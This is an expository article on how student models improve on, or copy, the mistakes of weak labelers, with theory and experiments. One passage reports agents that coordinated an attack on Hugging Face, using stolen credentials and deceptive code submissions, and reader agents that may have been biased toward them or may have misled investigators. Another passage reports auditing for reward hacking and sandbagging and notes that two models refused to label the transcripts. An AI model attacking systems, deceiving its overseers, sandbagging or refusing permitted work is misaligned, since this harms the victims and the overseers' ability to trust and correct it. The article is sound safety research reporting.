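Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a statistical model for patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the correct answer. The model, which is now also used for crowdsourced labels, estimates a confusion matrix for each observer.

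It alternates between two steps, which the crowdsourcing company Toloka describes in its software documentation. The first uses the current estimates of each labeler's error rates to calculate how probable each answer is for each example. The second treats those probabilities as provisionally correct and recalculates the error rates. The process can start from a majority vote, and it repeats until the estimates stabilize. Labelers who often agree with other reliable labelers end up with more weight.

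A case with two possible answers shows where the information comes from. Say labeler 1 is right with probability *p*₁ and labeler 2 with probability *p*₂, whichever answer is true. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is *a*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). This rearranges to

2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

Three labelers give three such equations with three unknowns, so the agreement rates determine the accuracies if the labelers are better than chance. For example, if three independent labelers are each 80% accurate, each pair agrees on 68% of examples. Then 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36, its square root is 0.6, and the estimated accuracy is (1 + 0.6)/2, or 80%, which matches the true accuracy.

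This method assumes that, for a given true answer, the labelers make mistakes independently. If the three labelers make identical mistakes, they always agree, and the method estimates their accuracy at 100%. With the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, each pair would agree on about 86% of examples, and the method would rate the labelers as 92% accurate when they are only 80% accurate.

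On Kohli's sentence pairs, Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each labeler's reliability, produced labels that were 70.7% accurate, slightly worse than majority vote. On a second task it was slightly better than majority vote, at 89.5% against 88.7%. Some training methods estimate reliability in a similar way while training the student, and mistakes that labelers share can distort those estimates in the same way.

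Agreement between two labelers is more informative when their labels come from different sources. *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (Chen, Yin and Tsang, 2025) compared four older language models with a much simpler labeler, which gives each text the label of the most similar texts in a small set that a user has labelled. Across ten datasets, each language model's agreement with the simple labeler correlated with its accuracy at 0.72 to 0.93, partly because some datasets must be easier for both. Choosing the model with the highest agreement identified the most accurate of the four on six of the ten datasets. In the worst case, the chosen model was 7.8 points less accurate than the best one.

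### When shared mistakes change a conclusion

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This favoured models that shared the grader's mistakes, just as a test on weak labels favours a student that copies its labeler. Graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate. A comparison between two models can therefore depend on which model does the grading.

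Shared mistakes also make results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues had ten model labelers (five small models, each with two kinds of prompt) compare 100 pairs of responses, for 1,000 votes in total. One response in each pair was already known to be better. They repeated the analysis on thousands of resampled sets of 100 pairs. A test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference between the better and worse responses in 79% of the sets, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once. On maths questions, the two tests almost always gave the same result. The extra findings weren't false, because the difference was real, but the first test would overstate the evidence just as much if there were no difference.

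### Reading 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to communicate with each other, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Three researchers had six days on site, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading.

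Some of the readers' errors looked like ordinary carelessness. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second GPT-5.6 Sol agent review the first one's account, it suggested that the account might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

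This error is systematic, and a second reading by the same model did not protect against it. METR warns that its report may make the agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was, or their coordination more impressive. About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves running GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers could not rule out that some of the readers had misled them on purpose, though they found no specific case. They checked what they could by hand and improved their prompts, but the readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers had to take much of it on trust. They also say that without AI, an investigation like this would have been impossible in the time they had.

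*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) followed this up by testing AI auditors on a different set of METR transcripts, which human reviewers had labelled for misbehaviour. At a false alarm rate of 5% on the harmless transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, where an agent games the scoring of a task, and about 80% of the sandbagging, where it hides what it can do. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label any of the transcripts.

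These results are good for estimating how common misbehaviour is, as Hall and Thompson conclude, but not for catching every case. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contained sandbagging, such an auditor would find about 80 of them and raise about 495 false alarms, so about one flag in seven would be right. The auditors also had an easier job than METR's readers, because they could decide whether a transcript contained a named kind of misbehaviour without giving a fair account of why the agent did it.

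## How can a student correct mistakes that follow a pattern?

When a labeler makes the same mistake on every similar example, a student can't correct it by learning the majority label. But which examples count as similar depends on the features a model uses. Suppose a labeler misses a false refund report whenever the agent writes "I've gone ahead and taken care of that". A student that responds more to meaning than to wording may group those transcripts with others that make the same false claim in different words. Most of the others have the right label, so the majority label in that group can be correct even though the labeler's errors follow a strict pattern in its own features.

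### A rule with two words

Lang and colleagues built a theory on this idea and illustrated it with film reviews. Their labeling rule marks a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and skips it if it contains neither. The rule wrongly marks "It is incredible that anyone paid to see this" as positive.

A bag-of-words student gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. It can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It then matches every weak label, including the wrong ones, but has no basis for classifying reviews with neither word. Since its training error is already zero, training provides no signal for improving the weights.

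The other student is a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. None of these numbers simply records whether the word "incredible" appears. The complaint about paying to see the film gets numbers similar to those of other complaints, so the student tends to give them all the same label.

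This student can improve on the rule in two ways. It can correctly label reviews that the rule mislabelled, which Lang and colleagues call pseudolabel correction. It can also do well on reviews that the rule skipped, which they call coverage expansion.

### Expansion

The theory starts with a *neighbourhood* for each example, such as all its fluent paraphrases. A student is *robust* at an example if it gives the same answer to the example and to all of its neighbours. *Expansion* measures how closely the wrongly labelled examples mix with the correctly labelled ones. Among examples with the same true answer, take any large enough group that makes up a share *s* of the correctly labelled ones. If the group's neighbours always include more than a share *c* × *s* of the wrongly labelled ones, the expansion is *c*. (Only groups that some available student could get right, and be robust on, have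 to pass this test.)

Suppose that, in the company's 10,000 transcripts, 20% of the labels are wrong among both the false reports and the honest transcripts, and the expansion is 0.8. Suppose also that a student is robust everywhere and right about all 8,000 correctly labelled transcripts. At least 80% of the 2,000 wrongly labelled transcripts have a neighbour among those 8,000 with the same true answer. Because the student is robust, it gives each of these the same answer as its neighbour, so it is right about at least 1,600 wrongly labelled transcripts. It is therefore wrong about at most 400 of the 10,000, an error rate of at most 4%.

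This student contradicts 1,600 labels, or 16%, and no robust student can contradict fewer. To copy more of the labeler's mistakes, a robust student would also have to get their correctly labelled neighbours wrong. If it gets a share *m* of the 8,000 wrong, it contradicts at least 8,000*m* + 1,600(1 − *m*) labels, which is smallest when *m* is zero. Copying the labeler's mistakes therefore makes the student fit the labels less well overall, so ordinary training pushes it towards the correct answers.

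The main theorem in Lang and colleagues' paper turns this into a general limit. With *f* for the student, *y* for the true answers, *ỹ* for the weak labels and α for the label error rate,

err(*f*, *y*) ≤ err(*f*, *ỹ*) + α(1 − 3*c*/2) + [2α/(1 − 2α)] × P(*f* is not robust)

The student's true error is at most the sum of three terms: its disagreement with the weak labels, a term that decreases as expansion grows, and a penalty for the examples on which the student is not robust. The second term becomes negative once *c* exceeds ⅔. Without any assumptions, the bound would be err(*f*, *ỹ*) + α.

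With α = 0.2 and *c* = 0.8, the second term is −0.04, so the true error of a fully robust student is at least 4 points below its disagreement with the labels. The formula would turn 12% disagreement into at most 8% error, but no such student exists, because expansion already forces at least 16% disagreement. At 16%, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 12%. A tighter version in the paper's appendix gives the 4% from the count above. For a fully robust student it is

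err(*f*, *y*) ≤ [err(*f*, *ỹ*) − α(2*c*′ − 1)] / (1 − 2*c*′α), where *c*′ = *c*/(1 − α + *c*α)

Both versions require α to be below one half and the student to fit the labels reasonably well. In this example, the simpler version applies up to 32% disagreement.

When *c* = 1, the tighter limit becomes (disagreement − α)/(1 − 2α), which is the disagreement identity for random noise, solved for the true error. Patterned errors therefore do no more harm than random ones when expansion is complete. Lang and colleagues show that this case includes a 1998 result by Blum and Mitchell about two models that see different parts of each example. Suppose the labeler reads only the conversation and the student reads only the log of database calls. If the conversation and the log are independent given the true answer, errors that depend on the agent's phrasing are random with respect to the log.

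The theory gives no such help when the labeler is wrong about a whole topic. If the labeler doesn't understand how the database records refunds in loyalty points, it may mislabel every false report about these refunds. Those transcripts' neighbours are also about loyalty points and have wrong labels, so expansion there is close to zero. Applied to each cluster separately, the theorem doesn't cover clusters where wrong labels outnumber right ones, like the hardest database papers in DBLP.

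### Examples without labels

Similar reasoning covers the examples that a labeler skips. Let a robust student be wrong about a share *u* of the skipped transcripts, and suppose these expand at rate *c* to both the correctly and the wrongly labelled ones. Its mistakes on skipped transcripts carry over to at least a share *cu* of the correctly labelled ones. Its right answers carry over to at least a share *c*(1 − *u*) of the wrongly labelled ones. Both kinds of transcript then count as disagreements with the labels, so

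disagreement ≥ (1 − α)*cu* + α*c*(1 − *u*)

and therefore

*u* ≤ (disagreement − *c*α) / [*c*(1 − 2α)]

With α = 0.2, *c* = 0.8 and 20% disagreement, the student is wrong about at most 8.3% of the skipped transcripts, although training included none of them. (If expansion holds only for groups above some minimum size, the limit can't go below that size.)

### Checking expansion on real reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, using the two-word rule as the labeler. To find neighbours, they used a model to paraphrase reviews without either word, and GPT-4 to rewrite a sentence to include the word that would give the right label. The student errors below are the worst of five training runs.

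| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Label error rate | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the labels | 12% | 29% |
| Limit on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error on reviews the rule skipped | 16% | 29% |

On negative reviews, the student made less than half as many errors as its labels. On positive reviews, where expansion was much lower, it did slightly worse than its labels. The theory correctly distinguished the two cases, since its error limit was below the label error rate only for negative reviews. On skipped reviews, the student did much better than guessing.

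This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't give practitioners an easy way to test for it. Measuring expansion requires true labels to identify which weak labels are wrong. Finding the worst-expanding group is also computationally intractable in general, so Lang and colleagues trained students on different samples and took the lowest expansion they found. The true minimum could be lower. The limits in the table also assume that the student is perfectly robust, which real models are not.

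The theory also covers students that are robust only on average, but with a weaker guarantee. If a student gives a random paraphrase a different answer 1% of the time, it can contradict itself on more than a tenth of the paraphrases for at most 10% of transcripts. If expansion is still 0.8 by a stricter measure that ignores a small share of the links between neighbours, the error bound in the running example rises from 4% to 9%, which is still below the labeler's 20%.

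In a separate test, the task was to outline densely overlapping cell nuclei in brain images. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) reports that the student's error was 0.17, lower than its labeler's, and that the theoretical limit was 0.32.

### Misfit as a projection

Expansion depends on which examples resemble each other. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked instead at which functions the student can express. Their labels are numbers, such as a score for how serious a false report is. The student starts with features from earlier training, and the weak labels only determine how it combines them. Error is the average squared difference between two sets of scores, and *misfit* is that difference between the trained student and its labeler. Their result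 is

student's error ≤ labeler's error − misfit

The student beats its labeler by at least the amount by which it fails to fit the labeler's scores.

We can picture each possible way of scoring transcripts as a point in space, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their scores. The functions that the student can express form a flat surface. The truth lies on this surface, but the labeler may lie above it. Training moves the student to the point on the surface nearest the labeler, which is directly below it and is called its projection. The truth, the student and the labeler then form a right-angled triangle, so by Pythagoras' theorem, the student's average squared error equals the labeler's minus the average squared difference between the student and the labeler.

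Suppose the truth is at (0, 0), the labeler is at (1, 2), and the student can reach any point on the horizontal axis but no others. The labeler's squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. The student ends up at (1, 0), where its squared error is 1 and its misfit, the squared distance from the labeler, is 4. It copies the part of the labeler's error that it can express and drops the rest. If the labeler is at (2, 1) instead, its error is still 5, but the student ends up at (2, 0) with an error of 4, an improvement of only 1 over the labeler. Two equally accurate labelers can therefore produce very different students, which matters when a company is choosing between labelers.

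The proof also works when the student's functions form a curved region, as long as the region is *convex*, meaning that a mixture of any two functions in it is also in it. Call the truth *g*, the student *s* and the labeler *w*. Expanding the square gives

‖*g* − *w*‖² = ‖*g* − *s*‖² + ‖*s* − *w*‖² + 2⟨*g* − *s*, *s* − *w*⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the average product of the two differences. Now move the student a small fraction *t* of the way towards the truth. Convexity keeps it inside the region, so it can't get any closer to the labeler than it already was. The move changes its squared distance from the labeler by *t*²‖*g* − *s*‖² + 2*t*⟨*g* − *s*, *s* − *w*⟩, which therefore can't be negative. Dividing by *t* and letting *t* shrink to zero shows that the final term in the first equation can't be negative either. The labeler's error is then at least the student's error plus the misfit.

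On synthetic data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain and the misfit matched almost exactly. They also found that with little data, a less expressive model can have better features than a more expressive one, which makes the less expressive model the "strong" one in their theory.

### What the misfit result assumes

The result requires squared error, a convex set of student functions, a student that fits the labels as well as it can, and a truth that the student can express. Without the last condition, a student with a large misfit can have a larger error than the labeler. For example, suppose the student is still restricted to the horizontal axis, but the truth is at (0, 3) and the labeler is at (1, 3). The labeler's error is only 1. The student ends up at (1, 0), where its misfit is 9 and its error is 10, because it can't reproduce the vertical coordinate, which the labeler had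 right. A badly trained student will also have a large misfit, so a large misfit alone is not a sign of success.

Charikar and colleagues also relaxed two of these conditions. If the student can only approximate the truth, or sees only a finite number of labels, the inequality still holds with extra error terms, which shrink as the student's features improve and the number of labels grows.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to cross-entropy, but with an unusual training objective. Ordinary training minimises the KL divergence, a measure of difference, from the labeler's probabilities to the student's. KL divergence isn't symmetric, and the theorem requires the student to minimise it in the other direction. The paper also weakened the convexity condition, which even a simple linear classifier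 that outputs probabilities doesn't meet. The student in this version mixes the outputs of *k* such classifiers, and the extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju had GPT-2 label four text datasets for three larger models of the same family. Larger students had higher misfit and lower loss on true labels, as the theory predicts, but the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. They attribute much of this gap to the students' features, since even students trained on true labels made substantial errors. When they replaced the true answers with the predictions of the best student trained on true labels, gain and misfit matched more closely. The theorem concerns loss, so it doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy, though accuracy usually improves when loss falls.

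*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removes the assumptions of convexity and that the student can represent the truth. It does this by averaging over the randomness in how the labeler and the student are trained. The resulting inequality has an extra term, which disappears when the student matches the average of all the labelers that could have produced it. Suppose the true score is 0 and a labeler is equally likely to give 3 or −1, depending on its training data. The labeler's average squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. A student that learned the average score of 1 would have a squared error of 1 and an average misfit of 4.

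In this version, the student can remove the 4, which is variance. Variance is the part of the labeler's error that would change with different training data. The 1 is bias, which every labeler trained this way shares, and it remains in the student. Xu and colleagues prove that, in one kind of regression, a large enough student approaches the average labeler, but we usually can't compute that average to check. If every version of a labeler would misread loyalty points in the same way, a student that matches their average will too.

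### Errors that a student is slow to learn

In the projection picture, the student drops the errors it cannot express. In practice, it may also drop errors that are just hard to learn. *Regularisation* is anything that keeps a student from fitting its labels as closely as it could, such as a penalty on large weights. It usually limits the student's use of minor features, which vary little between examples, more than its use of main ones. If 4 of the labeler's 5 units of error depend on minor features and 1 on a main feature, a well-chosen penalty can remove most of the 4 and leave the 1.

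Whether a ridge penalty helps the student improve on its labeler depends on how well the labeler was trained. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) studies how fast error falls with more data when both models have this penalty. If the labeler has the best possible settings, the student can't improve on its rate. Otherwise, if most of the labeler's error is variance, a student with the right size and penalty can always improve on that rate. If most of the error is bias, the student can do so only in some cases. The student's error may even fall toward zero at the best possible rate while the labeler's error never reaches zero.

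Stopping training early has a similar effect, because gradient descent usually fits the main features first. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so that only the second layer learns. In the best case, the student's error is proportional to the square of the labeler's, so halving the labeler's error cuts the student's to a quarter. This matches a limit that Medvedev and colleagues had already proved. For other targets and stopping times, Oliveira and Paquette find smaller improvements or none.

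A limited supply of weak labels can act as regularisation too. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) gave the labeler and student the same features and training rule, with no penalty or early stopping. The student fits every label, but when it has fewer labels than features, many combinations of weights fit equally well. The training rule selects the smallest of these weights, which can't fully reproduce the labeler. The student misses too much of the truth if it has too few labels, and learns the labeler's noise along with the truth if it has too many. It outperforms the labeler at some number of labels in between, and in some settings it does so in two separate ranges, with a range between them where it does worse.

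Unlike with random noise, more weak labels can therefore make a student worse. The proof is for linear models, but Zeinalpour and Najafi cite 2025 language-model experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage. When Zeinalpour and Najafi's student had more features than its labeler, adding too many labels removed the gain if labels were scarcer than features. If features were scarcer, more labels helped, but the student needed a minimum number of features to outperform the labeler.

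### Learning a hard cue from easy examples

The theories so far mostly keep the student's features fixed. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a small neural network that learns its features from the weak labels. The artificial examples contain easy cues, hard cues and noise. A hard cue can have a positive or negative sign without changing the right answer. A linear labeler can't use such a cue because it has to respond to opposite signs in opposite ways, but the student can use different units for the two signs.

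In the simulation, 40% of examples had only easy cues, 30% had only hard cues, and 30% had both. The labeler learned the easy cues and could only guess when there were none. It should therefore be right on the 70% of examples with easy cues and about half of the other 30%, or about 85% in total. Its measured accuracy was 85.1%.

Examples with both an easy and a hard cue let the student improve. The labeler gets them right because of the easy cue, and the student can learn from those correct labels what the hard cue means. It can then apply the hard cue to examples where the labeler guessed. Including lucky guesses, about three quarters of all examples with a hard cue have the right label, so the labels support the correct meaning of the hard cue more often than they contradict it.

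The same could happen with refunds. Suppose the labeler recognises a false report when the log contains an error message, but misses it when the agent never called the refund tool. Some transcripts may have both signs, such as an error from another tool and no refund call. The labeler marks these correctly because of the error message, and a student can learn from them that a missing call is also suspicious. If the two signs never occurred together, the student would have no such examples.

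The result depended on the number of weak labels and the length of training. With 75 labels, the student memorised all of them and was about as accurate as the labeler on new examples. With 2,000, it also memorised every label but became more accurate than the labeler on new examples. With 20,000, it became almost perfectly accurate on new examples early in training, while it still contradicted the labeler's wrong labels. Further training made it fit those labels too, and its accuracy on new examples fell.

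Oh and colleagues prove the early success but offer an explanation without proof for the later damage. Once the student has learned the cues, the correctly labelled examples have a very small loss and hardly affect its weights. The wrongly labelled ones still have a large loss, so they drive the rest of training, and the student begins to forget the hard cue. Early stopping therefore matters most for the model that has seen the most data.

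They also tested the idea on pairs of handwritten digits, with the digits 4 to 9 made very faint so they would be hard to learn. The labelers were about 86% accurate. Students trained on 500 weak labels did 1.4 points worse than their labelers on average. Students did about 2 points better than their labelers with 1,000 or 1,500 labels, and about 0.7 points better with 2,000 or 2,500. This fits the theory, but the rise and fall could partly be luck, because the students' accuracy varied by 1 to 4 points between runs and each setting had only five runs.

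### Fitting every label without becoming the labeler

The student with 2,000 labels in that simulation fitted all of the labeler's mistakes and still outperformed it, an effect called *benign overfitting*. This can happen when the student has a few main features that predict the correct label and many thousands of minor ones. It can fit most labels with the main features and each remaining wrong label with tiny adjustments to thousands of minor ones. On a new example, those adjustments mostly cancel out, so the main features determine the student's answer.

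Wu and Sahai (2024) proved an extreme case in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*. Their labeler is a linear model trained on a small number of true labels. Its features emphasise the relevant direction so weakly that its accuracy approaches chance as the problem grows. The student's features include all of the labeler's, so the student could copy it exactly, and it fits every weak label it sees. With few weak labels, the student also does no better than chance, but past a certain number, its accuracy on new examples approaches 100%. In some of these cases, the same student would have failed if trained only on the labeler's few true labels.

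The student succeeds because its features emphasise the relevant direction more strongly than the teacher's do. Each weak label carries only a little information about the correct answer, but that information adds up over many labels. The proof assumes idealised features with a bell-curve distribution and problems that grow without limit, so it doesn't show that a company can train a good detector on labels that are 51% accurate.

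Whether a student repeats a labeling error depends on how the error relates to the student's main features. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student doesn't repeat errors outside its main features on new examples, even if it fit them closely in training. It is held back by errors that its own main features can express but the labeler's main features miss. They used this result to derive a score that compares the two models' features without any true labels. The score correlated strongly with student performance in tests on molecules and text with 150 small models and 52 language models. Xue and colleagues also note that the expansion theory only explains students that underfit the wrong labels, so it doesn't cover benign overfitting.

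### Why doesn't a strong student simply imitate the labeler?

The objection that a powerful enough student should fit all of its labeler's mistakes is partly correct. In the misfit theory, a student that can express the labeler and fits it as well as possible makes the same predictions as the labeler, so its misfit is zero and it gains nothing, as Mulgund and Pabbaraju acknowledge. The same happens in any theory if the student has unlimited weak labels, can represent the labeler, and trains until no disagreements remain.

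But real training doesn't reach that limit. Many different functions fit a finite set of labels equally well but differ on new examples. Training favours some of these functions, usually those that rely on the student's main features. A student can therefore differ from its labeler even when it is able to imitate it. Wu and Sahai chose a student that can represent its labeler and agrees with it on every training example, yet it gives different answers on new ones.

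A stronger student may correct more of the labeler's mistakes or copy more of them. Better features can make the correct labels easier to learn than the mistakes, but a student that knows more may also recognise the mistakes as a simple pattern. A bag-of-words student copies the two-word rule because that rule is the easiest function for it to learn. A large language model would likewise copy a smaller model's mistakes if it could easily predict the smaller model's answers. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this on some tasks, where students did better if training stopped early.

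## Do strong models trained on weak labels improve because of those labels?

A language model has already learned from a lot of text before it sees any weak labels. It may already be better at the task than its labeler, in which case it can outperform the labeler without learning anything from the labels. The best-known experiments on weak-to-strong generalization do not rule this out.

### The OpenAI experiments

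Burns and colleagues published those experiments in December 2023. They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, so they had small models stand in for people and label data for large models. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

The gains depended heavily on the task. On 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. On chess puzzles, where the task was to give the best first move, students could recover more than 40% of the gap if the labeler was nearly as large as the student, but almost nothing with the smallest labelers. Results were worst in reward modelling, which means predicting which chatbot response people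 will prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap there, and almost never more than 20%. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers raised recovery on the language datasets to nearly 80%, but no method worked well on every task.

Burns and colleagues attributed the gains to what the student had learned in pretraining. A model that can write complicated code should also have some ability to tell whether the code does what the user asked. The labeler then only needs to elicit abilities the student already has, rather than teach it new ones.

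They also named two ways in which their setup may be easier than supervising future models. They call one *imitation saliency*. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so a model trained on people's faulty labels could learn to predict people's mistakes. The students in these experiments had no practice at predicting small models' mistakes, and may have avoided copying them for that reason.

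The other is *pretraining leakage*. The pretraining text probably contained questions similar to the test questions, with good answers written by people. No such examples would exist for a superhuman ability, so it might be harder to elicit. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an early image classifier, label pictures to train newer models that had already learned from unlabeled images. The newer models still became much more accurate than AlexNet, so a gain doesn't require this kind of leakage.

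### A replication with open models

EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5-0.5B as the labeler and Llama 3 8B as the student. It trained on 25 datasets and set aside four on which every model was almost perfect. On each of the other 21, the student outperformed its labeler.

Attempts to increase the gain mostly failed. The group had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the result, but two rounds of this didn't consistently improve performance. Training only on examples where the student's predictions were uncertain didn't help either, and neither did dropping the roughly 10% of labels that differed most from the predictions of a probe on the student's activations. The confidence term beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement could easily have been due to chance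 (*p* = 0.135).

EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already elicit nearly all of the student's ability on these tasks. If so, Llama might have scored almost as well with a good prompt and no weak labels. The replication can't show whether this is true, because it compares the trained Llama with its labeler and its ceiling, but not with Llama before training.

### Adding the untrained student

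*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) does include the untrained student. The paper is mainly about filtering out bad labels, but it also reports results without a filter. In each of two model families, the smallest model labelled multiple-choice questions on science and everyday situations, and the largest model trained on a random selection of up to 2,000 of those labels per dataset. The scores below are percent accuracy, averaged over five datasets.

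| | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Student before training | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Student trained on weak labels | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Student trained on true labels | 81.2 | 87.0 |
| PGR of the trained student | 83% | 97% |
| PGR of the untrained student | 81% | 78% |
| Share of the remaining gap closed by weak labels | 12% | 87% |

Weak labels added 0.9 points to the OLMo student's accuracy, while true labels would have added 7.4. The student's PGR was 83%, which would normally count as a great success for weak labels, but its PGR was already 81% before training because it started out 30.7 points more accurate than its labeler. Qwen's weak labels added 6.6 of a possible 7.6 points.

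The Qwen labeler was more accurate, and the two families had different pretraining. Either could explain the contrast, and these figures can't separate them.

The OpenAI experiments also suggest that weak labels sometimes contribute little. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting the model, with or without five worked examples. Prompting worked poorly for most model sizes but much better for the largest. For those models, five examples with true labels were about as good as fine-tuning on many of the tasks. Five examples with *weak* labels also did as well as, or better than, plain fine-tuning on weak labels. If five weak labels are as effective as a whole dataset of them, the student is unlikely to be learning the task from the labels.

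### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

The labels can still matter when the student already has the ability to do the task. Suppose a student can tell whether an agent falsely reported a refund, but doesn't know whether it should judge that or something else, such as whether the agent was polite. On 100 weak labels with a 20% error rate, its answers to the intended question would match about 80 labels, while its answers to an unrelated question would match about 50. This difference makes the intended question easy to identify despite the errors.

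Teaching the ability would take much more. A student model that didn't understand the company's database would have to work out from the labels which entries count as a refund, and each wrong label would be evidence against the right rule.

The same arithmetic shows why imitation saliency is a concern. The answers to "What would the labeler say?" match all 100 labels, so a student will learn to answer the intended question only if pretraining made it much more likely to do that than to predict the labeler. EleutherAI describes this as a prior belief outweighing the evidence, since the labels support the labeler's rules of thumb more strongly than they support the truth.

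An experiment at Anthropic distinguishes having an ability from using it when needed. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used each pretrained model to label its own training data, searching for a set of labels that the model could predict from one another. They then trained the model on those labels alone. The trained models spotted common misconceptions and checked maths solutions as well as models trained on true labels. Before training, the same models had often done no better than chance, even with a carefully designed prompt.

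A low score before training is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The 87% for Qwen3-14B does not necessarily reflect new knowledge, since the labels may have brought out an ability that the prompt given to the untrained student did not elicit.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which their method had to fail. They pretended to like poems about the sun, and counted a poem as better if it contained the word "sun". Llama 70B can recognise the word, but it had no information about this preference, and the method did no better than guessing. Even quite unreliable labels from someone who shared the preference could have conveyed it.

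### Measuring the difference in bits

If a student already has an ability, a few examples should be enough to bring it out. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a measurement. Before the student trains on each label, they record how badly it predicts that label. A label to which the student gave a probability of ½ costs 1 bit, and one it was sure of costs almost nothing. They then subtract the average cost of a new example after training has finished:

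excess description length = sum over all training labels of (cost before training on that label − final average cost on new examples)

Suppose two students both start by guessing, at 1 bit per label, and finish at 0.2 bits after 1,000 labels. One stays at 1 bit for the first ten labels, then drops to 0.2 and remains there, so its total excess above the final 0.2 is 10 × 0.8 = 8 bits. The other improves in a straight line over all 1,000 labels, so its excess averages 0.4 bits per label and totals 400 bits. Both students have the same scores before and after training, but the first pattern suggests elicitation and the second suggests teaching.

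The format of the answers can distort the measure. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example can show it which kind of reply is wanted. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. If the new examples also carry weak labels, the measure counts learning the labeler's habits as well as learning the task.

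*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper, applies this measure to real models and finds that a few bits from a single example can often bring a model to a large part of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. The paper covers arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Controlled experiments link the pattern to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

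*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limits the training differently, by changing only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters. This recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, even though so few parameters can store little new knowledge.

An ability can be partly present before training. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) examined how a model learns the identifier codes of medical terms. The model learned every code for which it already had some latent knowledge, and it learned the ones with the most latent knowledge earliest, after roughly four to eight passes through the data. Training may strengthen a faint existing association, which falls between eliciting an ability the model already has and teaching it a new one.

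### The same labels at different stages of pretraining

One way to test the role of prior knowledge is to keep the labels fixed and vary how much the student has already learned. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using copies of two models saved throughout pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained each copy to judge which chatbot responses were more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a 1-billion-parameter model.

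The earliest copies failed to outperform the labeler. Later copies did, and the gains then levelled off. For Pythia, the failures were mostly among about the first 15 copies, which cover only about the first 3% of pretraining because its developers saved copies very often at the start. The labels alone were not enough, but the student needed far less than a full pretraining run to benefit from them.

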